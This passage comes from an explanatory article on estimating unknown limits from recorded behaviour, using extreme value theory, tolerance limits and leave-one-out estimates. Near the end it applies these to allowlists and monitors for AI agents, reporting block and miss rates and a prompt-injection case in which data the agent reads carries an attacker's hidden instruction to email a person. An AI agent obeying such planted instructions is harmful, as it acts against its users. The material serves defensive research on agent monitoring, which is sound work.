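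A flat prior, which treats every 1 km/h band alike, gives more weight to high limits. The posterior is then proportional to L⁻ⁿ, and the chance that the limit exceeds t becomes (m/t)ⁿ⁻¹, as if there had been one run fewer. For ten runs, the results change only slightly: the chance that the limit is above 10 km/h rises from 11% to 13%, the median from 8.57 to 8.64 km/h and the mean from 8.89 to 9.0 km/h. A prior proportional to 1/L² acts like one extra run, and Minka notes that its posterior mean equals the unbiased estimate, which is 8.8 km/h here.

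With only one or two runs, the estimate depends heavily on the prior. If the warehouse had a single run at 8.0 km/h, the 1/L prior would give a median of 16 km/h, a 5% chance that the limit is above 160 km/h, and no finite mean. The flat prior would give no answer, because its posterior has an infinite total and can't be rescaled to add up to 1. With two runs, the faster at 8.0 km/h, the 1/L prior would give a median of 11.3 km/h and a mean of 16 km/h. The flat prior would give a median of 16 km/h but no finite mean.

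A known physical maximum can make the flat prior usable, but it then determines much of the answer. If the vehicle's top speed of 16 km/h caps the limit, one run at 8.0 km/h gives a median of 11.3 km/h. If the top speed is 32 km/h, the median is 16 km/h. After ten runs, either cap would change the median by less than 0.02 km/h, so the choice of prior matters much less with that many independent runs.

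### How the margin shrinks with more runs

The next table gives the margin in km/h that each rule adds to an observed maximum of 8.0 km/h. The second column is for a boundary with a 5% chance of exceeding the true limit. In practice, the observed maximum would also tend to rise with more runs.

| Runs | 5% chance of exceeding the limit | Geary's rule | Unbiased rule | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
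| 1 | 0.42 | 8.00 | 8.00 | 152.00 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 3.31 | 4.00 | 27.78 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 1.19 | 1.60 | 6.56 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 2.79 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 1.29 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| 100 | less than 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.24 |

Once there are more than a few runs, doubling the number roughly halves every margin. Most statistical errors shrink more slowly, with the square root of the sample size, so halving them takes four times as much data. Rohde (2007), in *Using the Uniform Distribution in Teaching the Foundations of Statistics*, points out that the error of the sample maximum shrinks in proportion to the sample size itself. The warehouse would need 32 runs for the 95% upper limit to be within 10% of the highest recorded speed.

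The 32 runs have to be independent. France warns that a slow sensor can report the same puff of air several times, which overstates the amount of evidence and makes the upper limit too low. Repeated runs by one driver could have the same effect. If the warehouse's ten runs contained only as much information as five independent ones, the unbiased margin would double to 1.6 km/h, and the 95% upper limit would rise from 10.8 to 14.6 km/h.

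The formulas also assume that the range starts at zero, which is doubtful because drivers with deliveries to make are unlikely to keep their top speed near zero for a whole run. Clark and colleagues extend the tank formula to serial numbers that start at an unknown value, and the same reasoning about gaps works for speeds. Ten speeds have nine gaps between them, so the estimate becomes the maximum plus one-ninth of the difference between the slowest and fastest runs. If the slowest run had a top speed of 5.3 km/h, the average gap would be 0.3 km/h and the estimated limit 8.3 km/h. The margin would be less than half the 0.8 km/h that the original formula gives for the same maximum.

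## What if behavior thins out or bunches up near the limit?

Few drivers spread their speeds evenly up to a limit, although the formulas behind the estimate of 8.8 km/h assume they do. Cautious drivers ease off as they approach the limit, so their runs thin out near it, while the runs of drivers in a hurry bunch up just below it. The tail exponent, α, measures how much runs thin out or bunch up.

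Suppose x is speed as a fraction of the limit, and the share of runs faster than x is (1 − x)^α. When α is 1, speeds are spread evenly and 10% of runs reach the top tenth of the permitted range. That share rises to 32% when α is 1/2 and falls to 0.1% when α is 3.

### How quickly the maximum approaches the limit

The highest of n runs should be close to the speed that one run in n exceeds. Setting (1 − x)^α equal to 1/n gives a gap below the limit of

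1 − x = n^(−1/α)

The exact average comes from the same reasoning as for even spread. The chance that the highest run is more than s below the limit is (1 − s^α)ⁿ, and adding this up over all possible gaps gives

average shortfall = ∫₀¹ (1 − s^α)ⁿ ds ≈ Γ(1 + 1/α) · n^(−1/α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The approximation holds for large n, and the table uses the exact integral.

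| α | 10 runs | 100 runs | 1,000 runs | Runs needed for a 1% shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.5% | 0.02% | 0.0002% | 13 |
| 1 | 9.1% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 99 |
| 2 | 27% | 8.8% | 2.8% | about 7,900 |
| 3 | 41% | 19% | 8.9% | about 712,000 |

When α is 3, a thousand runs by cautious drivers leave about the same gap as ten runs by drivers who spread their speeds evenly. Halving the gap for the cautious drivers takes eight times as many runs.

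If the warehouse knew α, it could correct its maximum of 8.0 km/h for the average shortfall. The estimated limit would be 8.1 km/h for α = 1/2, 8.8 km/h for α = 1 and 13.5 km/h for α = 3. The highest recorded speed is the same in all three cases, so the size of the margin depends almost entirely on α, which the warehouse can't determine from the maximum alone.

### The extreme value theorem

Nobody knows the full distribution of the drivers' speeds, but extreme value theory only has to describe its upper edge. *Extreme Binary Classification* (Gruffaz, Fawad and Nevalainen, 2026) compares the theory's main theorem to the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent values tend toward a bell curve, whatever distribution the values came from. The main theorem of extreme value theory is the equivalent result for maxima.

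Take the highest of n independent values, subtract one number and divide by another, choosing both to suit n. Without this rescaling, the maximum would pile up at the endpoint or drift off to infinity as n grew. If the rescaled maximum settles into a stable distribution that isn't a single point, the theorem says that this distribution belongs to one of three families. A single formula covers all three:

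G(x) = exp(−(1 + γx)^(−1/γ))

The sign of γ, the extreme value index, determines the family. A negative γ gives the Weibull family, which has a finite endpoint. A positive γ gives the Fréchet family, which has heavy tails and no endpoint, so a value far beyond the current record is always possible. A γ of zero gives the Gumbel family, where the formula becomes exp(−e^(−x)). Maxima from the normal and exponential distributions converge to this family after rescaling. Most distributions whose maxima do so have no endpoint, but some do.

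The warehouse model belongs to the first family. The probability that all n runs stay at least y · n^(−1/α) below the limit is (1 − y^α/n)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−y^α) as n grows. This matches the general formula if y stands for 1 + γx and α for −1/γ. A finite endpoint with a power-law approach therefore has

γ = −1/α

Evenly spread behavior has a γ of −1. Hurried drivers with an α of 1/2 have a γ of −2, and cautious drivers with an α of 3 have a γ of −1/3. The more gradually behavior thins out, the closer γ is to zero, and the harder it is to tell whether the endpoint is distant or doesn't exist.

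### Estimating the endpoint from the fastest runs

A companion theorem describes everything above a high threshold instead of just the maximum. If the first theorem applies, the amounts by which values exceed the threshold approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution. The share of these excesses larger than y is

(1 + γy/σ)^(−1/γ)

where γ is the same index as before and σ is a scale, here in km/h. This leads to the standard method of endpoint estimation:

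1. Choose a threshold u that only the fastest runs exceed, and set the other runs aside.
2. Subtract u from each remaining speed to get the excesses.
3. Find the values of σ and γ that make these excesses most probable.
4. If γ is negative, the estimated endpoint is u − σ/γ. Otherwise, the fitted distribution has no endpoint.

The last step works because a negative γ brings the share of larger excesses down to zero at y = −σ/γ.

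Suppose three of the ten runs exceeded 7 km/h and the fit gives a σ of 1 km/h. The next table shows how the answer depends on γ. It also gives the speed that one run in 1,000 would exceed, calculated from the same fit with a formula from *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026).

| γ | α | Estimated endpoint (km/h) | Speed that one run in 1,000 exceeds (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
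| −0.5 | 2 | 9 | 8.9 |
| −0.25 | 4 | 11 | 10.0 |
| −0.1 | 10 | 17 | 11.3 |
| −0.05 | 20 | 27 | 12.0 |
| 0 | none | none | 12.7 |

Changing γ from −0.1 to −0.05 adds 10 km/h to the endpoint but less than 1 km/h to the other estimate. Three excesses are too few to tell any of these rows apart.

### Why the estimates jump around

The first difficulty is choosing the threshold. A low threshold includes ordinary behavior that the generalized Pareto distribution doesn't describe, while a high one leaves too few excesses to fit. *Intensity-Based Estimation of Extreme Value Models for Highly Censored Data* (2026) still calls this choice an open problem.

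Research on the maximum human lifespan shows how much the threshold can matter. In *A general estimator for the right endpoint*, Fraga Alves, Neves and Rosário (2014) fitted the distribution to the ages of 1,272 women who died between 1986 and 2012 aged 110 or older. The oldest was Jeanne Calment, who lived to 122.4.

| Threshold age | Women above it | Fitted γ | Estimated maximum lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|
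| 110 | 1,272 | −0.061 | 135 |
| 111 | 639 | −0.078 | 131 |
| 112 | 338 | −0.045 | 142 |
| 113 | 164 | −0.016 | 191 |
| 114 | 82 | 0.170 | none |

Raising the threshold from 111 to 113 years added 60 years to the estimated limit, and raising it to 114 removed the limit altogether. Random error could account for much of this. In large samples, the standard error of the fitted γ is roughly (1 + γ)/√k for k excesses, as long as γ is above −1/2. With 82 women, that is about 0.13, so a fitted value of 0.17 isn't strong evidence against a slightly negative true value. *Socio-demographic inequalities in the maximum human lifespan* (2026) still uses the same endpoint formula for lifespans in Belgium and the Netherlands.

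An engineer who is certain that a limit exists could force γ to be negative. Junike and Oesting (2025) do this in *Accuracy estimation of neural networks by extreme value theory*, which studies the errors of a neural network that prices stock options. Those errors must have a maximum, because both the network and the true price are continuous functions on a closed, bounded range of contracts. Standard fits still often give a γ of zero or more, so Junike and Oesting devised an estimate that is always negative.

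They tried it on 100 test sets of 100,000 contracts each, using the 270 largest errors in each set. It worked well for error sizes exceeded by between one contract in 400 and one in 10,000. Beyond that point, the results were unreliable because the estimated endpoint was too uncertain. Each test set still had about ten contracts with larger errors, so the method became unreliable before it reached the edge of the data.

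### An estimator that doesn't need γ

Fraga Alves and Neves avoided estimating γ. Their formula, which the 2014 paper with Rosário extends to every case with a finite endpoint and a γ of zero or less, uses only the 2k highest values. If x₁ is the highest value, x₂ the second highest and so on, the estimate is

x₁ + Σ aᵢ (xₖ₊₁ − xₖ₊₁₊ᵢ), with aᵢ = log₂(1 + 1/(k + i))

where i runs from 0 to k − 1. The weights aᵢ add up to 1, so the margin is a weighted average of distances between fairly high values. It can't be negative, whereas Fraga Alves and Neves (2013) warn in *Estimation of the finite right endpoint in the Gumbel domain* that other methods sometimes put the endpoint below a value already in the data.

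Suppose the warehouse's ten top speeds were 5.3, 5.6, 5.9 and so on up to 8.0 km/h. With k = 3, the fourth, fifth and sixth highest are 7.1, 6.8 and 6.5 km/h, and the weights are 0.415, 0.322 and 0.263. The margin is 0.322 × 0.3 + 0.263 × 0.6, or 0.25 km/h, which puts the endpoint at 8.25 km/h.

This is close to the 8.3 km/h that the even-spread method gives for the same slowest and fastest runs. If the drivers were cautious, though, both figures could be far too low. The following table shows how far the estimator's average estimate would be from the true limit under the (1 − x)^α model, with k set to the square root of n, rounded down.

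| α | Maximum of 10 runs | General estimator, 10 runs | Maximum of 1,000 runs | General estimator, 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.5% too low | 5.3% too high | less than 0.001% too low | 0.1% too high |
| 1 | 9.1% too low | 1.4% too low | 0.1% too low | 1.2% too high |
| 3 | 41% too low | 36% too low | 8.9% too low | 5% too low |

With ten runs, the estimator barely improves on the maximum for cautious drivers and overshoots for hurried ones. It removes about two-fifths of the shortfall with 1,000 runs and an α of 3.

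Fraga Alves and colleagues tested it on 300 simulated samples of 1,000 values from each of four models, including this one. In one of the others, with α = 5, its average error was 0.041, compared with 0.128 for the generalized Pareto fit and 0.231 for the sample maximum. In another model with the same α, the Pareto fit did better, with an error of 0.095 against 0.129. These figures are too favorable to every method that requires choosing how many top values to use, because the comparison used the number that gave the smallest error, and finding that number requires already knowing the endpoint.

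In the simulations, the Pareto fit and another estimator based on averages of the excesses were very unstable when they used 100 or fewer top values. With α = 5, they stayed unstable until they used about 300, nearly a third of the sample. The new general estimator varied little over the whole range.

However, stability doesn't guarantee accuracy. For the lifespan data, Fraga Alves and colleagues chose the 487 highest ages. The general estimator gave a maximum lifespan of 122.9 years, only half a year above Calment's record, while the other two methods gave 128.3 and 135.6. Calculating a 95% upper bound of 133.2 years still required an estimate of γ.

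### Limits that behavior approaches even more slowly

The estimator was originally meant for finite endpoints in the Gumbel group, where γ is zero. In that group, behavior thins out faster than any power of the distance to the limit, as if α were infinite. Fraga Alves and Neves cite a study of the ultimate records in athletics that gave no estimate for several events because their estimated γ was too close to zero.

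One of their examples has a limit of 1, and the share of values above x is exp(−1/(1 − x)). On average, one observation in n then falls within 1/ln n of the limit. That distance is 0.14 for a thousand observations and 0.07 for a million, so halving it requires squaring the sample size. If drivers behaved like this, no realistic number of recordings would bring the observed maximum close to the limit.

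Fraga Alves and Neves simulated 1,000 samples at each of the sizes 100, 1,000 and 10,000 from this and two other models. They concluded that the estimator performs reasonably well. To choose k, they suggest plotting the estimate against k and looking for a stretch where the line is nearly flat. For a sample of 1,000 from the first model, k can in theory be as high as about 48, which uses the 96 highest values.

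### Uses in machine learning and AI safety

The method by Gruffaz and colleagues comes close to learning a boundary from demonstrations. It is for problems such as cancer screening, where missing a patient is much worse than a false alarm. They use extreme value theory to extend the range of scores among known patients past the most extreme score. They first test whether γ is zero or negative. If the test rules out zero, they use the general endpoint estimator. Otherwise, they assume an exponential tail, which has no endpoint, and extend the range to a chosen percentile of that tail.

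For the ten speeds above, the test can't rule out γ = 0, because its statistic is −0.56 and would have to be below −1.53. The three fastest runs exceed the fourth by an average of 0.6 km/h, so at the 95th percentile the method adds −0.6 × ln(0.05), or 1.8 km/h. This puts the boundary at 9.8 km/h. If the test had found a negative γ, the boundary would have been 8.25 km/h. With ten runs, the test has little power to detect a negative γ, yet its outcome changes the margin by a factor of seven.

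Gruffaz and colleagues had more data, with between 25 and 500 positive examples and many negative ones in each dataset. A version of their method had the best average performance on three of their four main datasets, measured by how many negatives it correctly rejected for each positive it missed. A wider range is the cautious choice in screening, just as a high estimate was for the drone searching for a smell. They warn that mislabeled examples can distort the boundary, since it starts from the maximum. A single recording of a driver who broke the limit would distort the warehouse boundary in the same way.

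Robot planning is another case where overestimating an endpoint is safe. Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, wanted to keep a robot where its learned model of its own motion could be trusted, so they needed the maximum rate at which the model's error could change between points. They sampled many pairs of points, took the steepest slope in each batch, and fitted a Weibull-family distribution to these maxima. They then used the upper end of a confidence interval for the distribution's endpoint, so that any mistake would probably make the robot more careful. This took 1,000 samples for a simple two-dimensional system and a million for a simulated drone. The stated probability of 97.5% is exact only in the limit of infinitely large batches.

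*Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies extreme value theory to rare, high costs during training, including in tasks with a speed limit. The algorithm must obey that limit but doesn't have to discover it, because the designers specify it.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used the theory to forecast rare language model failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, they estimated how likely each of 100 to 1,000 prompts was to produce a harmful answer. They converted the probabilities to a scale on which they expected a Gumbel-type tail, fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores, and extended it to predict the worst of up to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. This is easier than finding an endpoint, because they only had to predict how bad the worst of a stated number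 of prompts would be.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic, and it underestimated the highest risk for all eleven language models they tested. One possible cause of such errors is a rare kind of prompt that the smaller sample doesn't contain. They also showed that the straight line tends to overshoot when the tail is lighter than exponential. Speeds that stop at a limit have such a tail, so for the vehicle the overshoot would mean false permits.

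### How many demonstrations are enough?

Ten runs are too few to estimate α, so they can't locate the endpoint unless α is known from another source. More runs help at a rate that depends on α.

If drivers bunch near the limit, the sample maximum is a good estimate of it after a few dozen runs. Fraga Alves and colleagues cite a result that the maximum does about as well as one of the standard endpoint estimators when γ is below −1/2, which corresponds to an α below 2. But they describe values of γ above −1/2 as the most common in practice, and for those the maximum falls well short.

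When drivers' runs thin out near the limit, the Pareto fit needs at least 100 excesses, or about 1,000 runs if the excesses come from the fastest tenth. Even then, if the true α is 3, the 95% range would typically be about 2 to 5. If α were 10, it would take more than 300 excesses, or over 3,000 runs, to distinguish the tail from one with no endpoint.

With fewer runs than that, the general estimator is more practical, although its estimate for cautious drivers will usually be too low. In the lifespan data, its results stabilized only after about the top 100 values. All these counts assume independent runs, and they are for finding the endpoint, not the true limit.

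## How much permitted behavior will a boundary drawn at the edge of the data block?

A boundary at the highest of ten recorded speeds blocks about 9% of later runs on average, whatever the tail exponent. Suppose the same drivers make an eleventh run under the same conditions. Each of the eleven runs is equally likely to be the fastest, so the eleventh has a 1 in 11 chance of exceeding the boundary. In general, a boundary at the highest of n values blocks an average of 1/(n + 1) of later behavior.

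A boundary drawn at the edge of ten runs falls short of the limit by an average of 1.5% when drivers are in a hurry (α = 1/2) and 41% when they are cautious (α = 3), yet the blocked share is 9.1% for both. The warehouse can therefore estimate how often a boundary will block permitted behavior long before it has enough runs to estimate the limit.

### Tolerance limits

The 9% is an average over many possible sets of ten runs. In an unlucky set, every driver goes slowly, and a boundary at the maximum blocks far more than 9%. A tolerance limit accounts for this by stating how confident we can be that the boundary covers at least a given fraction of runs. The statistician Samuel Wilks worked out in 1941 how to calculate one without knowing the distribution, and *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (Hulsman, 2022) traces how others extended his method.

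Let b be the coverage the warehouse wants, and consider the speed that a share b of all runs stay at or below. The sample maximum is below that speed only if all n runs are, which has probability bⁿ. Therefore

P(coverage of the sample maximum ≥ b) = 1 − bⁿ

*Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017) lists sample sizes that follow from this formula, including these:

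| Coverage | Confidence | Demonstrations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40% | 10 |
| 90% | 95% | 29 |
| 95% | 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 95% | 299 |
| 99% | 99% | 459 |

From the warehouse's ten runs, we can be only 40% confident that a boundary at 8.0 km/h covers at least 95% of later runs. We can be 95% confident that it covers at least 74%, so it could block up to 26% of them.

If the warehouse suspects that its fastest driver broke the limit, it can discard that run and set the boundary at the second-highest speed. This boundary covers less than a share b of runs only if at most one of the n recorded runs exceeds the speed that a share b of runs stay below, which has probability bⁿ + n(1 − b)bⁿ⁻¹. For 95% coverage, that probability falls to 5% at 93 runs. A boundary with two ends, such as the lowest and highest temperatures recorded in a cold store, needs the same number of records. The n values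 divide behavior into n + 1 shares that are equal on average, and both rules leave out two of them, whereas a boundary at the maximum leaves out one.

McVittie, Lysy and Asgharian (2026), in *Sample Size Determination Under Selection Bias*, give a shortcut that Henry Scheffé and John Tukey published in 1944:

n ≈ (x/4) · (1 + b)/(1 − b) + (k − 1)/2

Here k is the number of shares left out, and x is a value from the chi-square table with 2k degrees of freedom. For 95% coverage and confidence, x is 5.99 when k is 1 and 9.49 when k is 2, and the formula gives 58.4 and 93.0. The formula requires a random, unbiased sample. In simulations with biased samples, McVittie and colleagues found that the true confidence was usually far below the stated 95%.

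Wilks's method can only place a limit at a recorded value, so it often gives more confidence than requested. *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) describes this as a major limitation in small samples. With 59 to 92 runs, for example, the maximum is the only recorded speed that meets the 95% standard for both coverage and confidence, and at 92 runs it gives 99.1% confidence.

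### Three guarantees that are easy to confuse

Conformal prediction, a family of methods for adding error margins to machine learning predictions, usually guarantees average coverage. With 19 runs, a boundary at the maximum has an average coverage of 19/20, or 95%. But 38% of sets of 19 runs would give a boundary with less than 95% coverage, because the average includes both lucky and unlucky sets. A tolerance limit is more useful to a warehouse that records one set of runs and then keeps the boundary for years. This requires 59 runs, which give an average coverage of 98.3%.

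Neither guarantee is a confidence interval for the endpoint. Suppose the warehouse recorded 59 runs and the maximum was still 8.0 km/h. The tolerance limit would be 8.0 km/h for any distribution of speeds, but the 95% upper confidence limit for the endpoint would be 8.4 km/h if speeds were spread evenly and 12.6 km/h if α were 3.

A tolerance limit also gives little indication of how much the boundary would move if someone repeated the recordings. Pál and Makai (2005), in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, criticize the 95% rule in nuclear safety because a second search for the limit often gives a higher value. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) illustrates the problem with simulated samples of 59 values each. The first sample had a maximum of about 45, and 234 of 1,000 further samples had a higher one. But that rate implies the first maximum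 covered about 99.5% of outcomes, well above the promised 95%. The criticism is fair if engineers want a stable estimate of the worst case, which Wilks's method doesn't provide.

### High coverage far below the limit

The next table shows how far below the limit a boundary can be and still have high coverage. It gives the boundary, in km/h, that would achieve each coverage, assuming a true limit of 10 km/h and the same (1 − x)^α model.

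| α | 95% coverage | 99% coverage | 99.9% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 | 9.9 | 9.99 |
| 2 | 7.8 | 9.0 | 9.7 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 7.8 | 9.0 |

With cautious drivers, a boundary at 6.3 km/h allows 95% of runs but blocks more than a third of the permitted speeds. It would rarely affect the human drivers, but it would restrict a controller that drives faster than they do. Coverage also weights every run equally, although the few fast ones may be urgent deliveries that matter more.

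### One estimate for every shape of boundary

Most behavior isn't a single number. A warehouse might record both the speed and the load of each run, and a software agent's log contains types of action with no natural order. The blocked share is still easy to estimate in these cases:

1. Set one demonstration aside.
2. Draw the boundary from the others.
3. Check whether the boundary would block the one set aside.
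4. Repeat this for every demonstration, and calculate the share that were blocked.

Statisticians call this a leave-one-out estimate. For a boundary at the maximum, only the fastest run falls outside the boundary set by the other runs, so the estimate is 1/n. This is slightly more than the true average of 1/(n + 1) because each test sets the boundary with one run fewer.

A boundary on speed and load together could be a convex hull, the shape a rubber band makes when stretched around all the points. Leaving out a point inside the hull doesn't change the hull, but leaving out a corner, or vertex, shrinks it so that the point falls outside. The share of points that are vertices therefore estimates how much permitted behavior the boundary blocks. Bradley Efron first noticed that, on average, the share of vertices among n points exactly equals the share of behavior outside the hull of n − 1 points.

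Suppose the boundary is a list of the action types in a log. An action left out of the log when the list is made falls outside the boundary only if no other action in the log has the same type. The estimated share of permitted behavior that the boundary will block is therefore the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the total number of actions in the log. This is the Good–Turing estimate. *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025) recounts that Alan Turing developed it while working to break the Enigma code. His colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953.

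Chatterjee and colleagues, whose factor for the tank problem appeared earlier, prove a single theorem that covers all three cases. It bounds the mean squared difference between the leave-one-out estimate and the share that the boundary actually blocks:

mean squared error ≤ 2δ′ + 4(n − 1)δ″/n + 2θ/n

δ′ is the average share of behavior that switches between allowed and blocked when the learner loses one of its n demonstrations. δ″ is the same average when it loses a second one. θ is the average product of the blocked and allowed shares when one demonstration is missing, so it can't exceed 1/4. If no single demonstration has much influence on the boundary, all three terms are small in a large sample.

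| Boundary | What falls outside when left out | Estimated blocked share | Bound on mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | the highest value | 1/n | 3/n |
| Convex hull in d dimensions | vertices | vertices/n | (6d + 7)/n |
| List of types | types seen once | types seen once/n | 5/(n − 2) |

The bounds hold for any distribution, so they are loose for small samples. For the ten runs, the first bound allows a root-mean-square error of more than 50 percentage points, when the real figure is about 8. In one example, Chatterjee and colleagues scattered 100 points evenly over a rectangle. Fifteen were vertices of the hull, which gives an estimate of 15%, and the hull left out 9.2% of the rectangle. The bound would have allowed an error of 44 points. Guaranteeing an error of at most 5 points takes 7,600 demonstrations in two dimensions and 26,800 in ten. These calculations are for a hull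 that has not been enlarged beyond the data.

Some boundaries are so unstable that no method can reliably estimate their coverage. In *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events*, Feldman, Kale and colleagues (2026) confirm that leave-one-out works for every rule that changes little when it loses a demonstration. They also construct cases where no estimator works. One such case has ten recorded runs and 1,025 yes-or-no features. One feature is true of every permitted run, and the others are coin flips. The learner picks the feature most common in the recordings and permits only runs that have it. About 37% of the time, exactly one of the coin flips also comes up "yes" in all ten runs. The data then provide no way to tell whether the learner's rule covers 100% of permitted runs or 50%. Feldman and colleagues prove that no estimator can get the root-mean-square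 error below 12.5 points in cases like this. A learner that searches a vast number of candidate rules risks the same problem.

### An allowlist for an AI agent

An allowlist is a list of permitted actions, and a system that enforces one blocks everything else or asks a person about it. Suppose a company builds an allowlist for an AI agent from a log of 10,000 legitimate actions, and 120 types of action appear in the log exactly once. By the Good–Turing estimate, about 1.2% of future legitimate actions (120/10,000) will be of a type not in the log, and the allowlist will block them.

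The bound in the table limits the root-mean-square error to 2.2 percentage points. Chatterjee and colleagues cite a sharper bound of 1/n by Herbert Robbins, which lowers the limit to 1 point. That is still nearly as large as the estimate, but the bound has to hold for every possible mix of actions. If the agent's tools allow at most 500 types, another of their bounds, 4N/(n − 2)² for N types, lowers the maximum error to 0.45 points.

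Blocking a small share of actions can disrupt a large share of tasks. If a task takes 20 actions and each has an independent 1.2% chance of being new, blocking every new action will interrupt 21% of tasks. New actions probably cluster in unusual tasks, which would lower this figure.

The estimate also depends on what counts as a type. If "read a file" is one type, it will appear thousands of times, and the list will hardly ever block a read, but it will also let the agent read a file of passwords. If every file is its own type, the list protects the passwords but blocks many harmless reads. Good–Turing measures only false blocks, so the broader definition will always score better on it.

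Some lists include an action only if it has appeared more than once. Claude Code, for example, has a built-in command that suggests actions to approve automatically. Classmethod's *I tried having Claude Code organize the commands I always manually approve* explains that it scans up to 50 recent sessions and proposes up to 20 read-only commands that appeared at least three times. It leaves out any that could run arbitrary code, however common they are. This exclusion is necessary because frequent use in a log doesn't show that a command is safe.

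Leave-one-out also works for a boundary that requires three appearances. An action falls outside if its type appears three times or fewer in the whole log, since leaving it out brings the count to two or less. If the company's log also had 60 types seen twice and 40 seen three times, the estimate would be (120 + 2 × 60 + 3 × 40)/10,000, or 3.6%, triple the false blocks from requiring only one appearance. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) uses a similar threshold to estimate how often a deployed machine learning system will meet conditions for which it has too little data.

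Predicting how many new types the agent will eventually need is much harder. Chatterjee and colleagues point out that the classic formula becomes unstable when the future period is at least as long as the log, because small changes in the counts can then greatly change the estimate.

### Measured errors of permissions learned from logs

Cloud services already generate permissions from observed behavior. According to AWS's *access analyzer policy generation*, Amazon's tool drafts a policy from up to 90 days of recorded activity, and an administrator can review and customize it. *Secure IAM on AWS with Multi-Account Strategy* (2025) warns that the generated policy might be too strict. For instance, a job that runs once a year has about a one-in-four chance of running during a 90-day window.

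For AI agents, researchers have begun to measure both errors. *AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) learned access policies for two applications, a research assistant and an IT support system, from 60 harmless runs of each, then tested the policies on 80 new harmless runs and 20 with malicious or misleading inputs. The policies wrongly rejected eight of the harmless runs (10%) and wrongly accepted two of the malicious or misleading ones (10%). Six more harmless runs failed because the agent's language model invented file names or proposed irrelevant tools. The policies flagged these too, but Abaev and colleagues count them separately.

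Each policy includes ranges for numbers such as input length and processing time, running from the lowest to the highest value in the 60 runs. A single limit set at the maximum of 60 runs would block 1.6% of later runs on average, but each policy has several such limits for every tool, and their false blocks add up. Abaev and colleagues allowed values up to twice the recorded limit, except for the permitted hours of the day. Even so, four of the eight false rejections came from inputs up to five times longer than expected or processing times up to ten times longer.

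The rules for text had the opposite problem in small samples. A language model wrote them as general patterns, and patterns based on only ten runs accepted practically any text. With 60 runs, the patterns became much more restrictive, whereas a sample maximum can only stay the same or rise as runs are added.

Sequeira and colleagues trained the Agent-Sentry monitor on four-fifths of their data and tested it on the rest, which is like leave-one-out testing with larger groups. The better version blocked under 4% of harmless runs and missed under 4% of attacks. On tasks written for two other benchmarks, the same version blocked 35.6% of harmless runs and missed 9.1% of attacks. Users in those tasks often told the agent to look up a payee or an amount in a file instead of stating it, which looked like an attack to a monitor that had rarely seen such requests. An estimate of how much harmless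 behavior a boundary will block is therefore valid only for behavior like that in the log.

Sequeira and colleagues also describe a case that no list of approved values can get right. In some tasks, the user asks the agent to email a woman named Lily. In others, the data that the agent reads contains an attacker's hidden instruction to email her. A list that includes her address lets the attack succeed, and one that omits it blocks the legitimate emails. Their monitor handles this by tracking where the address came from and whether the user asked for an email.

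A list of permitted tools can also come from a plan drawn up for each task, rather than from logs. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) tests this kind of list. The plans included 91.5% of the actions that harmless runs needed but fully covered only 84.9% of the runs, because one missing tool is enough to stop a task. The list blocked 16.2% of harmless tasks, and about 10% of attacks still succeeded. A stricter audit lowered the attack success rate by 7 percentage points but raised the flag rate for harmless tasks by 24 points.

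| System | Harmless runs or tasks blocked | Attacks or misleading inputs let through |
|---|---|---|
| Policies from 60 runs (Abaev and colleagues) | 10% | 10% |
| Agent-Sentry, familiar tasks (Sequeira and colleagues) | 3.6% | 3.2% |
| Agent-Sentry, tasks from other benchmarks (Sequeira and colleagues) | 35.6% | 9.1% |
| List from a plan (*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*) | 16.2% | about 10% |

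These rates come from different tasks and attacks, so they can't be used to rank the methods. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that the field has no agreed evaluation criteria, and it recommends measuring false denials as well as prevented attacks. Some of the samples are also very small. Two false permits in 20 attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 32%.

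## How should a boundary be enlarged when behavior has many dimensions?

A speed limit can only move up or down. If the warehouse records both the speed and the total weight of each run, the permitted region becomes an area on a chart, and the recordings don't show its shape. *Methods for Estimation of Convex Sets* (Brunel, 2017) points out that a finite sample can't support conclusions about an unknown region without some assumption about it. The simplest common assumption is convexity, which means that if two behaviors are permitted, every behavior on the straight line between them is permitted too.

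The assumption that the safe region is convex can be wrong even for a simple vehicle. Suppose the brakes can absorb only a limited amount of energy, and the energy of the moving vehicle is proportional to its weight times the square of its speed. A 400 kg vehicle at 8 km/h and a 1,600 kg vehicle at 4 km/h have the same energy, so if one can stop in time, so can the other. Halfway between them on a chart of weight and speed is a 1,000 kg vehicle at 6 km/h, which has 41% more energy and may not stop in time. If the engineer charts the logarithms of weight and speed instead, the brake limit becomes a straight line and the safe region is convex. Whether the assumption holds can therefore depend on how the engineer measures behavior.

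*Statistical analysis of measures of non-convexity* (2022) describes a test for convexity. The test takes the convex hull of the sample, finds the point in the hull that is farthest from its nearest recorded point, and divides that distance by the width of the sample. A large result suggests a hole or a dent in the region. The test needs a large sample, because ten recordings leave wide gaps even when the region is convex.

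### Correcting the area of the hull

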